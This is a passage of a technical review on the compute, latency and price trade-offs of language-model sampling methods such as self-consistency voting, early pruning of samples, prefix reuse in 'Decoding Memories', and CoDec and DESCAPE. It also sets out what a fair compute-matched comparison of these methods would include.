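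Sultan and Astudillo (2025), in *Confidence-Weighted Token Set Cover for Early Hypothesis Pruning in Self-Consistency*, point out that methods that sample in small batches and stop once the answers agree can take longer than generating all the answers at once. If a program with a budget of 16 answers generates four at a time and stops after two batches, it halves the computation but roughly doubles the wait. The same trade-off applies to voting methods that use confidence to decide when to stop.

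Companies that sell access to a model usually charge by the token, whether or not the model generates the answers in parallel. In May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. A 200-token question with a 500-token answer therefore cost $0.0064, and eight separate requests cost $0.0512. The price per token is the same whether the provider's servers are busy or idle, so the customer gets no discount when the extra answers use idle machines.

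### A price comparison from May 2026

Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories*, compared the price of a ten-sample vote with that of a confidence system that uses four samples. The system combines three signals:

- whether a separate model's lists of possible answers include the correct one
- how close the reasoning comes in meaning to each possible answer shortly before it ends
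- how confident the model says it is

The paper gives total costs of $0.2839 for the vote and $0.1379 for the confidence system, a saving of 51%. Each total is the sum of six per-question costs, covering two models (Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6) on three sets of multiple-choice questions, although the paper describes it as the cost per question. A question cost an average of about $0.047 with the vote and $0.023 with the confidence system. Savings in the six settings ranged from 43% to 54%.

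Most of the saving comes from using fewer samples. If the cost of a vote is proportional to the number of answers, a plain four-sample vote would cost about $0.114 on the same summed basis, 60% less than the ten-sample vote. The confidence signals add about $0.024, or a fifth, so they need to outperform the plain four-sample vote by enough to justify the extra cost.

The paper doesn't establish that the extra candidates make answers more accurate. Its main measure is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones across questions. On that measure, the four-sample system had a median AUROC of 0.78, against 0.71 for an eight-sample vote. This is weak evidence that the system chooses better answers, and in a related test the two approaches chose the same answer to 94% of questions.

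A deployed system also couldn't compute the first signal as the paper describes it, because a judge model compares the lists of possible answers with the known correct answer, which the system wouldn't have. Without that signal, the advantage may be much smaller. When Boubnovski Martell and colleagues repeated the test with a different model for measuring closeness in meaning, the closeness signal alone beat the eight-sample vote by a median of only 0.027.

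Judging by the prices, the sampled answers were short, averaging at most about 140 to 550 tokens depending on the setting, even if the whole charge was for output. For models that write thousands of tokens of reasoning, the cost of proposing and judging answers would matter less, and the saving could approach 60%.

### Reusing work between samples

Sampled answers to the same question often begin with the same words. In tests by Gao and colleagues, more than a quarter of the words in Llama-2-7B's sampled answers were in openings shared with other samples. If two samples begin "The capital of Brazil is", the model's probabilities for the next token are identical, so they only need to be computed once.

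*Decoding Memories* takes advantage of this by storing each finished sample with its logits and key-value cache. While the text of a new sample matches the beginning of a stored one, the program draws the next token from the stored probabilities instead of running the model. It resumes normal generation at the first token that differs. This basic version doesn't change the probability of any answer.

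Two further steps increase reuse by making the samples more alike. If a stored token had a probability above 0.8, the program always reuses it. For tokens it classifies as unimportant, the program multiplies the stored logits by 1.4, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature. On TriviaQA, basic reuse skipped 56.9% of Llama-2-7B's token computations, and the two additions raised this to 66.8%.

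The reported speedup of "up to 3x" corresponds to that highest share, since skipping two thirds of the work would cut the time to a third. The measured time in that case fell from 1,778 to 627 seconds, a factor of 2.8. In the other seven combinations of model and question set, it fell by a factor of 1.9 to 2.5. Peak memory rose by 722 megabytes, or less than 3%.

When the researchers used the samples to detect false answers, the average AUROC across detection methods barely changed. They state that no single result fell by more than 2.9 points, but their table shows a drop from 65.1 to 60.1 for one method with Mistral on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions.

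The shortcuts are riskier when the goal is to find a better answer. Suppose the model gives Plymouth a probability of 0.85 and Provincetown 0.10. Once a stored sample contains Plymouth, every later sample that reaches the same point and matches it will take Plymouth too, so a reranker would have no Provincetown candidate to choose. The basic version avoids this problem and still accounts for most of the reuse.

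Reuse also requires earlier samples to finish first. On an idle machine, generating ten answers as one batch could be faster, even though it takes more computation. *Decoding Memories* is therefore more attractive when total computation matters more than the wait.

### Dropping weak samples early

Sultan and Astudillo keep the samples running in parallel but drop some before they finish. The model writes a block of tokens for each sample, and the program then decides which to continue:

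1. Calculate each sample's confidence from the geometric mean of its token probabilities.
2. List the distinct tokens that each sample contains.
3. Rank the samples by $(1 - \text{confidence})$ divided by the number of distinct tokens, lowest first.
4. Go down the ranking and keep a sample only if it contains a token that none of the samples already kept contains.
5. Stop once the kept samples cover every token in the group, and drop the rest.

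Samples with lower rank values come first. A sample with a confidence of 0.9 and 50 distinct tokens has a rank value of 0.002, so it comes before one with a confidence of 0.8 and 40 distinct tokens, which has a rank value of 0.005. The second sample continues only if it adds something new. The blocks get shorter as the answers grow, and the process ends with a vote among the remaining samples.

On two sets of mathematics problems, five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters often matched the accuracy of an ordinary vote with 10 to 35% fewer tokens. Larger budgets allowed greater savings. On MATH500, the smallest Qwen model saved 14.5% with eight samples and 34.2% with 32. The researchers used the test results to find the block size where accuracy reached that of the ordinary vote, and measured the savings at that size. A developer who had to choose the block size in advance might save less.

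The full method beat a control that dropped the same number of samples at random in 92.5% of the study's 40 test settings. It beat a version that used only confidence in only 65% of settings, so confidence seems to contribute more than variety. The method would rarely help with short factual answers, because even the smallest first block was 64 tokens long and many such answers would be complete before the first decision.

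### Costs that speed tables leave out

Time per token doesn't account for response length, and with Llama, DESCAPE's responses to Natural Questions were much longer. If the speeds measured on TruthfulQA also apply there, a complete response took about 1.2 seconds instead of 0.3, or four times as long. Mistral's responses were slightly shorter with DESCAPE, so a complete response took about 7% longer.

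Preparation work doesn't appear in the tables either. To train CoDec's probes, Liu and colleagues first had to sample and grade 8,000 answers for each of the three larger question sets. For TruthfulQA and WikiQA, GPT-4 graded about 5,700 answers. DESCAPE needs a new layer search and new training signals for every model. This is one-time work, so it matters much less for a service that answers millions of questions than for a small project.

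A second model, such as the 70-billion-parameter reference models that Chang and colleagues used, has to stay in memory even if it rejects few passages. Their Gemma pair is more practical because the 27-billion-parameter reference model needs about 54 gigabytes and could share an 80-gigabyte processor with the small model.

CoDec and DESCAPE need the model's activations and control over the choice of every token, so a customer who receives only finished text can't use either. That customer can still sample several answers and choose the most common one, or pay for another model to check them.

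### What a fair comparison would include

A fair test would give each method the same amount of computation, counting every draft, check and call to another model. By that standard, CoDec should be compared with a vote over eight answers and DESCAPE with a vote over five, but neither evaluation included a vote. The test should also include greedy decoding, to show whether the extra computation was worthwhile. For open-ended text, universal self-consistency could replace the vote.

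Comparing methods at one computing budget isn't enough, because some improve faster than others as the number of candidates grows. Sultan and Astudillo plot accuracy against the number of generated tokens for votes of 4 to 64 samples, so readers can see whether pruning beats starting with fewer samples. Researchers should also rerank the same candidates by a random score, set all thresholds before the test, and report answer length and the share of refusals.

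The methods should run on the same hardware and software, once with a single request and once on a full server, because the best choice may differ between the two. Generating seven candidates with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about as much arithmetic as generating one greedy answer with a 56-billion-parameter model. On a full server, where computing capacity is scarce, the larger model may be the better choice. In the earlier comparison, Llama-3-70B answered 11 percentage points more trivia questions correctly than Llama-3-8B, while CoDec's gain on TriviaQA with the base Llama-3-8B was less than one point.

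For a single user, though, generating seven candidates with the smaller model can be faster than running the 56-billion-parameter model. The processor has to read seven times as much memory for each token from the larger model, so generation takes about seven times as long, if the model fits on the processor at all. With the smaller model, the processor reads the weights once per step for all seven candidates, so the extra candidates add little to the wait.
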